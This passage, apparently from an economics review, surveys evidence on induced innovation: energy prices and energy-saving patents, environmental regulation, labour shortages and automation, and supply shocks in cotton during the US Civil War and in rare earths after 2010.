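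The managers' answers might not be much help in estimating σ, because the effect of doubling the number of researchers differs little between low and high values of σ. With cognitive labour at 30 per cent of cost, twice the researchers would raise research effort by 18 per cent at σ = 0.5 and by 26 per cent at σ = 2. Ten times the researchers would raise it by 37 per cent at σ = 0.5 and by 172 per cent at σ = 2.

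## Energy prices, environmental rules and energy-saving patents

Economists have much better data on energy than on AI research. Oil prices rose steeply twice in the 1970s, fuel taxes differ widely between countries, and patents and shop catalogues record the inventions and products that followed.

### Air conditioners and water heaters

Newell, Jaffe and Stavins tracked three household products through Sears mail-order catalogues in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change* (1999). They recorded the price, capacity and energy use of 735 room air conditioners on sale between 1958 and 1993, 275 central air conditioners (1967 to 1988) and 415 gas water heaters (1962 to 1993). From these data, they estimated that cutting energy use by 10 per cent in 1975 added about 4 per cent to the cost of building a room air conditioner, 12 per cent for a central air conditioner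 and 40 per cent for a water heater.

The models on sale can become more efficient because every model becomes cheaper to build and run, or because efficiency becomes cheaper relative to other features. Manufacturers can also choose to sell the more efficient of the models they already know how to build, which is closer to substitution than to invention.

Energy prices had no detectable effect on the general rate of improvement, but they did lower the extra cost of an efficient room air conditioner. Three years after a 10 per cent rise in the price of electricity, that extra cost was about 10 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. The estimate for central air conditioners was similar but less certain, and there was no sign of an effect on water heaters.

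Newell and his co-authors then simulated what would have happened if energy prices had stayed at their low level of 1973.

| Change in average efficiency, 1973–1993 | Room air conditioners | Central air conditioners (to 1988) | Gas water heaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 29.7% | 58.9% | 11.2% |
| Caused by higher energy prices | 8.2% | 16.1% | 5.1% |
| Caused by efficiency standards | 7.1% | none yet | 7.6% |
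| Autonomous | 12.7% | 36.8% | −1.1% |

The parts don't sum exactly to the total because the model is not linear. Higher prices account for between a quarter and a half of the gains, but these figures include changes in which known designs manufacturers sold. Such changes probably explain most of the price effect for water heaters, where prices seem not to have affected the technology.

The induced gains were also much smaller than the price rises that caused them. Electricity became 24 per cent more expensive relative to manufacturers' other inputs over the period, and the response to prices made room air conditioners about 8 per cent more efficient. With that gain alone, cooling a room would have cost about 15 per cent more than in 1973. Gas became 69 per cent more expensive, and the price-induced gain in water heater efficiency offset very little of that.

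Buyers also had to notice the price of energy before manufacturers responded to it. Before the US government required labels showing how much energy each model used, electricity prices had almost no effect on the average efficiency of room air conditioners on sale. Afterwards, a 10 per cent price rise increased average efficiency by nearly 9 per cent within five years. Central air conditioners had no labels until 1988 and showed no comparable change in the early 1980s, which suggests that the labels mattered.

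### Patents after the oil shocks

Inventors filed 10 successful US patent applications on solar energy in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (2002) used US patents from 1970 to 1994 to find out how typical this rise was. He measured patents in each of 11 energy technologies as a share of all successful patent applications by American inventors, so that a general rise in patenting would not look like a response to oil prices.

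Popp assumed that inventors predict future energy prices from past ones and give most weight to recent years. In *Lessons From Patents* (2003), he reports that the long-run elasticity of energy patenting with respect to energy prices is 0.354, and that each year's price counts for 0.829 times as much as the next year's. The first-year elasticity is therefore about 0.06. A lasting 10 per cent rise in energy prices increases energy patenting by 0.6 per cent in the first year and by 3.5 per cent eventually. Half of the eventual increase arrives in just under four years.

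A permanent doubling of energy prices would raise energy patenting by about 28 per cent. Solar patents grew far more than that, but they started from almost nothing.

Patenting in most of these technologies peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp argues that this happened because inventors had used up the best opportunities. He estimated how useful existing knowledge was from how often later patents cited earlier ones. Over time, new energy patents became less likely to be cited, and inventors filed more patents when they had more useful knowledge to build on.

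When Popp replaced his measure of knowledge with a simple time trend, the estimated effect of energy prices became negative. He argues that the trend is a bad substitute because opportunities run out fastest when research is most intense, which is also when prices are high. This is reasonable, but the positive elasticity then depends on citations being a good measure of what inventors had left to discover.

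Ley, Stucki and Woerter later found almost the same figure in a study of industries in 18 OECD countries over 30 years. When average energy prices over the previous five years were 10 per cent higher, industries produced 3.4 per cent more green inventions. The effect was larger at longer lags.

Neither study measures what inventors expected prices to do. If they thought the high oil prices of the 1970s would not last, an elasticity based on actual prices understates how they would respond to a permanent change. High prices also lead to new policies. The US law that required energy labels dates from 1975, two years after the first oil shock. Newell and his co-authors point out that government-funded research may have produced some of the gains they call autonomous. A national study that compares one year with another cannot easily separate the effects of such policies from the effect of the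 price itself.

### Clean and dirty cars

Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, avoided part of this problem by comparing car-technology firms that faced different fuel prices in the same year. Toyota depends more on the Japanese market and General Motors on the American one, so a fuel tax in Japan matters more to Toyota. They calculated a fuel price for each firm by averaging prices across countries, weighted by where the firm had sought patents between 1965 and 1985 and by the size of each economy. For a firm with 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany, American prices would get twice the weight of German ones, before the adjustment for size. Changes in fuel taxes caused much of the difference in fuel prices between countries.

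The data include 6,419 "clean" patents, on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, and 18,652 "dirty" ones, on internal combustion engines. They cover only inventions that their owners protected in the United States, Europe and Japan, which excludes most worthless inventions. Of about 3,400 firms and individual inventors between 1986 and 2005, those facing higher fuel prices filed more clean patents and fewer dirty ones the following year.

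The number of clean patents rose from 10 per cent of the number of dirty ones in the 1980s to 60 per cent in 2005. The study shows that firms more exposed to expensive fuel moved further towards clean technology than other firms did. It does not show that fuel prices caused the overall rise, because its method removes any change that affected all firms alike.

Firms also tended to keep filing the kind of patents they already had many of, whether dirty or clean. Being in a country where other firms were already doing clean work also led inventors to do more of it. A high value of δ, the state dependence in Acemoglu's model, would produce this path dependence. A fuel tax therefore has to overcome the advantage that combustion engines have built up.

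The fall in dirty patents is harder to interpret. Many patents on combustion engines save fuel, including those on electronic fuel injection. Aghion and his co-authors call such inventions "grey", and their theory does not predict how a higher fuel price affects them, because it makes each litre saved worth more but also leads fewer people to buy petrol cars. *Fueling the innovative process* describes an earlier study by Berry and colleagues, which found that petrol price shocks led to significantly more patents on combustion engines. Inventors may therefore save petrol by improving the engine in some periods and by replacing it in others.

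Better engines don't necessarily save petrol. Aghion and his co-authors cite Christopher Knittel's estimate that the fuel efficiency of passenger cars rose by only 6.5 per cent between 1980 and 2004, while their horsepower rose by 80 per cent. Engineers had learned to get more out of each litre, but manufacturers used most of the improvement to make cars faster and bigger.

### Existing inventors and new ones

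Firms can produce more clean-energy patents by giving their existing clean-energy inventors more work, moving engineers from fossil fuels, or hiring newcomers. *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition* (Dugoua and Gerarden, 2023) examines which of these they do by tracing the careers of about 870,000 people named on patents for generating electricity. It counts renewable and nuclear power as clean. In a typical year, only 10 per cent of active energy inventors had recently worked on both clean technologies and fossil-fuel or other higher-emission ones.

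Natural gas is the main competitor of clean electricity in many markets, so expensive gas makes clean inventions more valuable. When gas prices rose by 10 per cent, people who already had clean patents filed about 5 per cent more the next year. Over three years, the same price rise increased the number of clean inventors with no earlier patents by about 6 per cent, and the number who came from fossil fuels and related fields by about 5 per cent. It had no clear effect on the number from outside energy.

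Inventors who switch from fossil fuels respond fairly strongly to energy prices in percentage terms, but they are few and normally account for about 4 per cent of clean patents. Dugoua and Gerarden predicted from their estimates that a carbon price of $51 a tonne would make clean patenting over ten years 26 per cent higher than at the 2014 rate. That carbon price would have raised the price of gas by 54 per cent in 2014.

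| Source of the extra clean patents | Share of the increase |
|---|---|
| Inventors who already had clean patents | 71% |
| People who had never patented before | 23% |
| Inventors from fossil fuels and related fields | 7% |
| Inventors from outside energy | −1% |

People without earlier clean patents normally produce about half of all clean patents, but they account for a much smaller share of the response to a price rise. The version that Dugoua and Gerarden published in 2025 reaches the same conclusion. Higher prices mainly increase the output of a limited group of specialists, and enlarging that group may take training as well. Ten years is also a long extrapolation from responses measured over three years, because gas prices vary with the weather, wars and pipelines.

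The study includes a test of whether lasting price changes matter more than temporary ones. From 2009, shale drilling made gas much cheaper in North America than elsewhere, and inventors had good reason to expect it to stay cheap. When Dugoua and Gerarden used only this price change, the effect on the number of clean patents was about the same as before. But when they gave more weight to frequently cited patents, the elasticity rose from 0.64 to 0.96. Inventors may be more willing to attempt difficult projects when they expect a price to last. If so, the 2022 jump in European gas prices, most of which had reversed by mid-2023, gave them less reason to start such projects than a smaller but permanent rise would have.

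### Carbon markets and efficiency standards

The European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005, requires large industrial sites to hand over a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Smaller sites are exempt, which allowed Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre to compare firms in the market with similar firms outside it. In a 2016 article, they estimated that the market raised the regulated firms' low-carbon patenting by as much as 10 per cent. Because these firms file only a small part of Europe's low-carbon patents, the Europe-wide increase was just under 1 per cent.

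A carbon market raises the price of polluting and lets firms decide how to respond, while a standard sets a target they must meet. Between the passage of the American appliance standards in 1987 and their enforcement in 1990, the average efficiency of room air conditioners and water heaters on sale rose about 2 per cent a year faster than it would have otherwise. But Newell and colleagues think this happened mainly because manufacturers dropped their least efficient models, which would raise the average even if the best models did not improve.

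American rules on sulphur dioxide from power stations show how the form of a rule can affect what people invent. Before 1990, most new coal-fired plants had to install a scrubber, a device that cleans exhaust gas, and remove 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide. Popp found that inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing the gas, since nobody gained from removing more than 90 per cent. The Clean Air Act of 1990 replaced this rule with tradable permits. Inventors then filed fewer scrubber patents, but the new ones made scrubbers more effective. In 1995, the first year of trading, power companies installed 11 scrubbers that removed at least 95 per cent of the sulphur dioxide, letting through at most half as much as a 90 per cent scrubber.

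The old rule led to more patents than the permit system. It required every new plant to have a scrubber, so many firms had a reason to make scrubbers cheaper, whereas under the permit system a firm could also burn cleaner coal or buy permits. ITIF's *What Do We Know About Environmental Innovation* (2019), a review of the evidence, cites a study in which market-based policies consistently led to more innovation and other policies did not. The scrubber case suggests that the choice of policy may matter more for what inventors try to improve than for how much they invent, since a market rewards any reduction in pollution and a fixed standard rewards only cheaper ways of meeting it.

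### Can regulation pay for itself?

In 1991, the business economist Michael Porter proposed that tighter environmental rules could lead to enough innovation to raise productivity. If he was right, a well-designed rule could make an economy richer even without counting the benefit of cleaner air.

There is some evidence that environmental rules encourage innovation. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found in 1997 that when American industries spent 10 per cent more on controlling pollution, they spent 1.5 per cent more on research, but found no link between pollution spending and patents. Popp estimated that an average scrubber patent saved power companies $6 million in total and took about $1.5 million of research. But the companies had installed the scrubbers because of the rules, so the savings reduced the cost of complying without showing that the rules paid for themselves.

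Acemoglu remarked in 2010 that Porter's hypothesis had unclear theoretical foundations, and his theorem about scarce labour helps to provide them. A rule that limits fuel use has much the same effect as a fall in the supply of fuel, so it speeds up technical advance if the technology is strongly fuel-saving. For the advance to raise net output, firms must also have been neglecting it before the rule took effect, and such neglect cannot occur in his fully competitive economy.

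Even when technology advances, the gain has to exceed the direct cost of using less fuel. Technology that only augments fuel cannot achieve this in Acemoglu's model. Let E be the amount of fuel and A_E its productivity, so that production depends on effective fuel, A_E · E. An inventor raises A_E until the gain from a slightly higher value equals its cost:

E × (marginal product of effective fuel) = cost of raising A_E a little further

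Suppose a rule reduces E and the inventor responds by raising A_E. The right-hand side does not fall, because further improvements never become cheaper in this model. Since E on the left-hand side is smaller, the marginal product of effective fuel must rise, which requires less effective fuel. The new technology therefore never fully replaces the lost fuel, and output falls.

If fuel accounts for 5 per cent of costs and σ is 0.5, for example, a rule that cuts fuel use by one per cent raises fuel's productivity by at most 0.47 per cent. With that gain, output falls by about 0.03 per cent, compared with 0.05 per cent if technology had not changed, so induced innovation offsets nearly half of the loss.

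Porter's hypothesis is more likely to hold for technologies that replace the burning of fuel, as some machines replace workers. Acemoglu thought environmental technologies might substitute for carbon in this way, and he credits Joshua Gans with a theoretical explanation of the hypothesis that uses the same framework. The gains from a rule could also exceed its cost if the firms that first respond to it discover something that many others, at home and abroad, can use. None of the studies above measures all of these gains against the full cost of a rule.

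### Energy saved and research forgone

To measure how patents affected energy use, Popp matched energy patents with 13 energy-intensive industries that used them. He built up a stock of knowledge for each industry, in which a patent's influence grows as firms adopt the invention and fades as it becomes obsolete. Induced innovation accounted for about a third of the change in energy use that followed a price change, and ordinary substitution for the rest. When he replaced the stock of knowledge with a time trend, the estimated effect of substitution grew to about the size of the two effects combined. Lau and Yotopoulos had warned about confusing invention with substitution in this way. Many standard estimates of how firms respond to energy prices therefore include some of the effect of invention.

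The savings can also take a long time to arrive. Clancy notes in *When Extreme Necessity is the Mother of Invention* that much of the benefit of research begun during the oil shocks came after energy prices had fallen again. Patents respond within a few years, but firms and households are slow to replace power stations, furnaces and cars.

The median patent in Popp's 13 industries saved $14.5 million of energy in the long run, and these industries spent an average of $2.25 million on research for each patent. Popp adds that the net gain to society is smaller if energy research takes scientists away from other fields, where research also benefits society far more than the firms that pay for it.

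The evidence on how much green research displaces other research is mixed. Ley and colleagues found that a 10 per cent rise in energy prices raised the number of green inventions by 3.4 per cent and the ratio of green to other inventions by 4.8 per cent, which implies that other inventions fell by about 1.3 per cent. If one invention in ten were green, industries would lose more than three other inventions for each green one they gained. But this calculation depends on a small difference between two estimates, either of which could be slightly wrong. Calel and Dechezleprêtre found no fall in other patents at firms in the carbon market, but the increase in low-carbon patents was small, so any displacement would have been hard to detect.

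Expensive energy may reduce total research spending. Evan and Holý (2020), in *Economic Conditions for Innovation*, studied research spending in 29 OECD countries from 2003 to 2017. Businesses spent less on research when oil was more expensive, but government and university spending did not change with the oil price. They conclude that a company can afford to invent ways to use less of an expensive input only after another input becomes cheaper. Their data cover research of every kind, so energy-saving research could have grown while the total shrank. Oil prices also move with the world economy, which affects research budgets in other ways.

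The same trade-off may appear in estimates for the whole American economy, where energy-saving progress seems to have been faster when labour-augmenting progress was slower. Clancy warns that this pattern rests on only three data points.

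## Labour shortages and labour-saving inventions

Induced innovation is harder to test with wages than with energy prices. Better machines can raise wages by making workers more productive, so a country with advanced machinery and high wages may have high wages because of the machinery. Economists therefore look for cases in which workers left, arrived or became more expensive for reasons unrelated to technology. By Acemoglu's theorem, a shortage of workers should speed up strongly labour-saving inventions and slow down those that raise the marginal product of labour.

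### Farm machines after the Bracero programme

Between 1942 and 1964, the Bracero programme let Mexican labourers do seasonal work in the United States, mostly on farms. At its height, it supplied almost half a million workers a year. The American government raised the wage farmers had to pay these workers in 1962 and ended the programme at the end of 1964, hoping to improve pay and employment for American farm workers.

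*Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017) compares states by how many of their seasonal farm workers were Mexican in 1955. The six most exposed states, which included California and Texas, lost about a third of their seasonal workers. Yet farm wages there rose no faster after 1964 than in states that had employed few Mexicans, and more slowly than in states that had employed none. American workers did not gain jobs either. Farmers do not seem to have rehired the same Mexicans illegally, since almost all of them went home and border arrests barely rose over the next few years.

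The study's model implies that losing a third of the workforce would have raised wages by about 13 per cent if farms had kept the same methods, equipment and crops. The data rule out an increase that large. Farmers had instead changed how they worked and what they grew.

A tomato harvester that roughly doubled the amount each worker picked had been on sale since the late 1950s, but few growers had bought one. As soon as the programme ended, Californian growers, who had relied heavily on Mexican workers, adopted it rapidly, while growers in Ohio, who had employed hardly any, did not. Machines for picking cotton and for thinning and weeding sugar beet also spread faster in states that had relied more on Mexican workers, although the sugar beet data include only one year after the programme. All these machines existed before the shortage, so their spread was adoption rather than invention.

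Losing workers reduced output most where farmers had no machine to replace them. No such machines were available for asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery or pickling cucumbers, and production of these crops fell sharply in the exposed states relative to other states and stayed low. Tomato and cotton production fell only a little and soon recovered.

Wages may also have risen in some of those crops. The Working Immigrants blog post *Melons, pickles and post-Bracero employer response* (2017) summarises the economist Donald Wise's work on Californian winter melons, which also had no harvesting machine. Wise estimated that production fell by 23 per cent, wages rose by 67 per cent and the number of American workers grew two and a half times. This could be consistent with the statewide wage figures, because a large rise in one small crop would hardly change a state's average.

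### Patents for harvesting machines

*Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (San, 2021) tests whether the shortage also led to new machines by counting American patents for harvesting and mowing that mentioned any of 16 crops. It compares crops instead of states because a lettuce harvester invented in one state works just as well in another. In 1964, foreign workers did 55 per cent of the seasonal work on lettuce but only 2 per cent on tobacco.

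After the programme ended, each additional percentage point of foreign labour led to 3.3 per cent more patents for a crop, or 2.3 per cent more when San gave extra weight to frequently cited patents. A foreign share 16 points (one standard deviation) higher led to nearly three extra patents a year for a crop. The average before 1965 was about four patents a year per crop.

Patenting began to rise almost immediately, which suggests that some machines were nearly ready before the shortage. But the effect lasted at least 15 years, much longer than inventors would have needed to finish old projects. Patents for the least exposed crops hardly changed, so inventors do not seem to have simply moved from one crop to another.

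San also compared inventions for different kinds of farm work. The table shows the effect of one more percentage point of foreign labour on each kind of patent.

| Kind of work | Share of a crop's labour | Change in patents | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working the soil | about 15% | −0.5% | −2.0% to 0.9% |
| Cultivating | 26% | 0.9% | −0.1% to 1.8% |
| Harvesting | 50% | 3.1% | 2.3% to 4.0% |

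San argues that inventors have most to gain from replacing workers in the tasks that use the most labour. A tomato harvester brings in the same crop with fewer people, whereas a new fertiliser raises the output of a given number of workers. The theorem predicts the pattern in the table if harvesting patents are more often strongly labour-saving than other patents. However, most of the Mexican workers had been harvesting, so the shortage was also worst in harvesting. The table would look much the same if inventors had responded only to the size of the shortage in each task.

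The new machines did not make up for the farmers' losses. In states that had used the programme, farmland in the more exposed counties lost value relative to farmland in the other counties, and it had not recovered by 1982. San notes that Richard Hornbeck and Suresh Naidu found something similar in the American South, where farmland lost value in areas that lost low-skilled black workers, even though those areas adopted more advanced technology. Land values do not include any benefit to consumers or to farmers elsewhere who later used the machines, so they cannot show whether the economy as a whole gained or lost.

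### Ageing workforces and robots

The end of the Bracero programme was a sudden shock to one industry, whereas ageing affects a whole country and firms can foresee it decades in advance. Workers under about 55 do most of the manual work in factories, so Acemoglu and Restrepo measured ageing by the change in the ratio of workers over 56 to those aged 21 to 55.

In countries where the ratio of older to middle-aged workers rose by 10 percentage points more, firms installed 1.6 more robots per thousand workers between 1993 and 2014, compared with an average increase of three across all countries. Ageing alone accounts for about 35 per cent of the differences between countries in robot adoption. In 2014, Germany had 17.1 robots per thousand industrial workers and the United States had 8.4. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that this gap would have been half as large if the American population had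 aged as fast as the German one.

Automation could affect a country's age structure, for example by discouraging young immigrants. To avoid this problem, Acemoglu and Restrepo used birth rates from 1950 to 1984, before most robots existed, to predict ageing, and found similar effects. Ageing before 1990 did not predict robot adoption, but the ageing that demographers expected after 2015 did, which is consistent with firms planning ahead.

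Ageing countries also seem to have invented more automation technology. A 20-point difference in ageing, about the gap between Germany and the United States, went with 24 per cent more robotics patents relative to all patents. Patents on computers, nanotechnology and pharmaceuticals showed no such increase. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on adoption. Once Acemoglu and Restrepo allowed for each country's total patents and the size of its manufacturing industry, the estimate fell by more than a third and was no longer distinguishable from zero, although it remained clear among OECD countries.

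Trade data support the link with invention. The same 20-point difference in ageing doubled a country's exports of robots relative to its exports of other equipment and components. Germany and Japan, both with old workforces, made and exported over 80 per cent of the robots installed worldwide in 2017. A country with a young workforce can therefore adopt robots developed in response to a shortage elsewhere.

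### The wages that machine makers' customers pay

A company that makes industrial robots has more reason to care about wages in the factories that might buy them than about wages near its own laboratory. Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *Induced Automation Innovation*, estimated the wages paid by potential customers of 3,236 firms by averaging manufacturing wages across 41 countries. Like Aghion and his co-authors in their study of cars, they gave more weight to countries where a firm had previously sought patents and to larger economies.

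They then counted each firm's automation patents from 1997 to 2011. A patent counted as automation if terms such as "robot" and "numerical control" were common in its technical class. They included only inventions that firms had tried to protect in at least two countries, which left out many of the least valuable ones.

When the cost of low-skilled workers rose by 1 per cent for a firm's customers, the firm filed between 2 and 5 per cent more automation patents two years later. Its patents for other machinery changed little or not at all. When high-skilled workers became more expensive, automation patents fell by a similar percentage. One would expect this contrast if automation replaces low-skilled workers but needs skilled people to install and run the machines.

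Wages in a firm's home country could rise for reasons that also affect its research, such as a tax reform. The strictest estimates therefore compare firms from the same country that sell to different foreign markets, and these estimates are at the upper end of the range. Increases in minimum wages also had a positive effect, though usually a smaller one.

Germany's Hartz reforms of 2003 to 2005 provide a test in the opposite direction, because they cut long-term unemployment benefits and the cost of employing people in low-paid jobs. Low-skilled labour costs then stopped rising, while high-skilled costs kept going up. Foreign machine makers that depended more on the German market subsequently produced fewer automation inventions, in absolute terms and relative to their other machinery inventions. Hémous and colleagues published the study in 2025 with the same main finding, that higher low-skill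 wages increase automation patents but not other machinery patents.

An elasticity of 2 to 5 is far larger than the 0.35 that Popp found for energy prices and energy patents. Part of the difference may come from the sample, which includes only firms that filed at least one automation patent during the period studied, and counts only patents in a narrow group of technologies with an obvious use for replacing workers. The response of manufacturing research as a whole could be much smaller.

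Hémous and colleagues also point out that a wage rise can increase adoption of an existing machine only until every firm has it, whereas an invention can lead to further inventions. They found that firms produced more automation patents when other inventors around them had produced many, but a firm's own past automation patents predicted slightly fewer new ones. In Acemoglu's terms, state dependence seems to work through knowledge that firms share.

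In a simulation, a lasting 10 per cent fall in skilled wages relative to low-skilled wages from 1995 to 2009 directly raised automation's share of machinery patents by about 2 percentage points. The increase was 4.3 points when the simulation included the effects of shared knowledge and firms' own past patents.

### Local and economy-wide shortages

Suppose wages rise by 10 per cent in a region that accounts for 2 per cent of a machine maker's market. The average wage its customers pay rises by only 0.2 per cent, so at an elasticity of 2 to 5 the firm would file 0.4 to 1 per cent more automation patents. If wages rose by 10 per cent across its whole market, it would file roughly 20 to 60 per cent more.

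A local shortage should therefore lead mainly to the adoption of existing technology. Ethan Lewis found that American metalworking and equipment plants adopted more automation during the 1980s in cities that received fewer low-skilled immigrants. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that American areas where the workforce aged faster were more likely to have companies that install robots. In both cases, plants could buy technology developed for a much larger market.

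Danzer, Feuerbaum and Gaessler (2024), in *Labor supply and automation innovation*, found that immigration affected local invention. About 2.5 million ethnic Germans moved to Germany from eastern Europe between 1990 and 2006, and most of those who found work took low-skilled jobs. From 1996, most West German states assigned new arrivals to regions by quotas set without regard to local job markets. Immigrants who moved away within three years lost their welfare benefits, so few moved.

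Danzer and his co-authors compared 127 regions that received different numbers of these workers. When immigration increased a region's low-skilled workforce by 10 per cent, automation's share of its patents fell by 3.3 percentage points. For the average region, that meant about 2.5 fewer automation patents a year. The number of other patents hardly changed. The effect was largest in the fourth year of the policy and then faded.

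The reduction came mainly from large manufacturers and from inventions that changed how they made their products. These firms were inventing for their own factories, so the local supply of workers mattered more to them than it would to a company selling robots worldwide.

The effect appeared only in regions where employers had trouble finding workers, and it came through higher employment rather than lower wages. This fits Fellner's reply to Salter, which depended on a tight labour market. When immigrants filled the vacancies, firms had less reason to automate even though wages had not fallen.

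### Migration and the overall rate of invention

Two studies of mass migration before the Second World War suggest opposite effects of labour scarcity on invention. Andersson, Karadja and Prawitz found that Swedish municipalities more exposed to emigration to the United States in the nineteenth century went on to produce more inventions, as Hémous and colleagues report. Doran and Yoon found that the arrival of low-skilled immigrants in the United States in the early twentieth century increased the overall rate of innovation, according to Danzer and colleagues. If the effect Doran and Yoon found also works in reverse, restricting immigration would have reduced invention.

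The results may differ because the two countries were developing different kinds of technology. If American manufacturers were designing factories that needed many low-skilled workers, each improvement would have been worth more when such workers were plentiful. Swedish inventors may have had more opportunities to replace the workers who left. Both results would then fit Acemoglu's theorem.

Migration also changes more than the number of workers. Immigrants buy goods, which enlarges the market for new products, and some of them become inventors. Emigrants may send home money and ideas. The Bracero workers came only for a season and spent little of their pay in the United States, so their departure was closer to a pure loss of labour.

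The Swedish study did not separate inventions that replaced workers from those that made them more productive, and the American result covers all innovation. Labour-saving inventions could therefore have risen while other kinds fell by more, or the reverse. Danzer and his co-authors did separate automation patents from others in the German regions, and found that more workers meant less automation but no clear change in other invention.

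## Sudden changes in supply: cotton, rare earths and skilled workers

Studies of energy prices and wages measure how inventors respond to an input's price, but they cannot test strong equilibrium bias, in which induced technology raises the relative price of an input that has become more abundant. To test this, economists need a large change in supply that inventors did not cause, and good records of inventions and prices.

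### Britain's cotton mills during the American Civil War

In 1860, 77 per cent of Britain's imported cotton came from the United States and 17 per cent from India. When the Civil War began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded the Southern ports. Output in the British cotton industry fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of workers lost their jobs or had their hours cut. India's share of imports rose to 34 per cent in 1861 and 74 per cent in 1862.

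Indian cotton competed with the cheaper American grades, but it was much harder to prepare for spinning, as Hanlon (2014) explains in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*. Its seeds were small and clung to the fibre, and the gins that removed seeds from American cotton tended to cut Indian fibres short. Middlemen added dirt and salt water to make the cotton heavier, and shippers pressed it into tight bales for the long voyage. To use Indian cotton, the industry needed better gins, better openers and scutchers to loosen and beat the fibre, and better carding machines to remove the dirt.

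Hanlon sorted British spinning patents from 1855 to 1876 into 22 technologies and compared these three kinds of machine with the other 19. The three technologies' share of patents was 4 to 6 per cent before the war, rose above 15 per cent during it and fell back to 6 per cent by 1867. He estimates that wartime patenting in the three technologies was about 3.5 times its pre-war level, relative to the others. The increase was even larger for patents whose owners later paid £50 to keep them in force, as fewer than one in five did, though this estimate is less certain.

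Simple changes came first. Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker, received orders to alter at least 1,085 carding machines during the war. New gins took longer, and gin patents peaked in 1863 and 1864. Dobson & Barlow's order books show no gins before the war, but the firm then went through four designs in about four years.

Mills also came to waste less Indian cotton. Hanlon attributed the jump in waste between 1860 and 1862 to the switch to Indian cotton, which implies that mills lost 22 per cent of its weight, compared with 9.6 per cent for other cotton. By 1866–1868, the loss on Indian cotton had fallen to between 15.5 and 17.9 per cent, a reduction of 19 to 30 per cent. The calculation is rough, and some of the reduction may have come from workers getting used to the material.

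Waste from other cotton stayed at about 10 per cent. Inventors had made the substitute easier to use but had done little to save the scarce American cotton, as Acemoglu's model predicts when two inputs are gross substitutes. Whether these inventions fit the popular version of induced innovation depends on how broadly one defines the input. If the input is all cotton, they did save a scarce input, because mills got more yarn from each bale.

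### The price of Indian cotton

If technology had not changed, Indian cotton should have become cheaper relative to American cotton and stayed cheaper while it was relatively abundant. Hanlon collected prices from *The Economist* to test this. For comparison, he used Brazilian and Egyptian cotton, which also became more abundant relative to American cotton. Each had supplied only about 3 per cent of Britain's cotton imports in 1860, too little to attract much invention.

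The table uses yearly estimates from Hanlon's (2015) *Supplement to "Necessity is the Mother of Invention"*. The last column shows the change in the relative price of Indian cotton since 1852–1858, minus the change for Brazilian and Egyptian cotton.

| Years | Price of Indian cotton as a share of low-grade American | Change compared with Brazilian and Egyptian cotton |
|---|---|---|
| 1852–1858 | 84% | – |
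| 1860 | 91% | −7 points |
| 1862 | 76% | +12 points |
| 1863 | 88% | +25 points |
| 1864–1865 | 83% | +22 points |
| 1866–1873 | 90% | +21 points |
| 1874–1875 | 79% | +6 points |

The relative price of Indian cotton fell at first, started to recover in October 1862 and returned to its 1850s level within about a year. The relative prices of Brazilian and Egyptian cotton mostly stayed low. Britain imported five times as much Indian cotton in 1866 as in 1858, when a rebellion had disrupted supplies, yet its relative price was about the same in both years.

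There is stronger evidence that the price recovered than that it rose. During the war it returned to its 1852–1858 average, but it reached its unusually high 1860 level only briefly, in mid-1863. After the war it was higher, but only about as high as in 1860.

Hanlon considered several other explanations. Better Indian cotton would not raise these prices, because each price is for a fixed grade. Traders also complained that quality was getting worse. If buyers had moved towards cheap cloth, low-grade American cotton would have gained as well. The recovery began before most of the new gins existed, but many patents for other machines had already been filed, and traders who could store cotton for a year had reason to consider future prices. He could not rule out learning by doing, since machine makers who switched to gins may have found improvements simply because they were making more gins.

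### How substitutable the two cottons were

In Hanlon's version of the model, which has no state dependence, strong bias requires an elasticity of substitution (σ) above 2. At exactly 2, the relative price returns to its old level.

Estimates of σ vary widely. Douglas Irwin had earlier estimated it at 1.96. Using the same method, Hanlon got 2.19 for the 20 years before the war and 2.38 for the 20 years after it, but with large margins of error. He also estimated σ using the length of the American growing season, which changed the supply of American cotton for reasons unrelated to technology. Those estimates ranged from 13 to 55 and were based on only 24 years of data. Nearly all the estimates are above 1, so the prediction that inventors would work on Indian cotton is fairly secure.

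The first year of the war suggests that σ was well above 2. Measured by import shares, Indian cotton became at least 12 times as abundant relative to American cotton between 1860 and 1862. With fixed technology and a σ of 2, its relative price would have fallen by about 70 per cent. It fell by only 17 per cent, close to what a σ of 13 implies. Stocks of American cotton and hopes of better machines may have kept Indian cotton's relative price up, but the two cottons may also have been very close substitutes.

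If they were, a return to the old price is less impressive, because the price had not fallen far. The model's long-run formula would also predict a far larger increase in the relative price of Indian cotton than any in the data. The cotton episode supports the model's prediction about the direction of invention much better than its prediction about the size of the price effect.

### Rare earths after 2010

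Rare earths are 17 metallic elements that manufacturers use, often in tiny amounts, in magnets, catalysts, lasers and screens. In 2009, China mined 98 per cent of the world's supply. In July 2010, it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72 per cent, and that September it reportedly halted shipments to Japan during a territorial dispute. By 2011, prices outside China had risen between 10-fold and 45-fold. They then fell gradually, and China removed the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

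Mills could replace American cotton with Indian cotton, but many users of rare earths had no close substitute. Europium, for example, had no known replacement as the red phosphor in screens. When a scarce input is a gross complement to other inputs, the model predicts that inventors will try to get more output from each unit of it.

Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (*Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, 2025) tested this by measuring how exposed each manufacturing industry was to the restrictions. Their measure combined the value of the rare earths the industry needed, including those in its components, with a rating of how hard each element was to replace. They then used a language model to identify patents for inventions that made better use of rare earths or avoided them, and to assign each patent to an industry.

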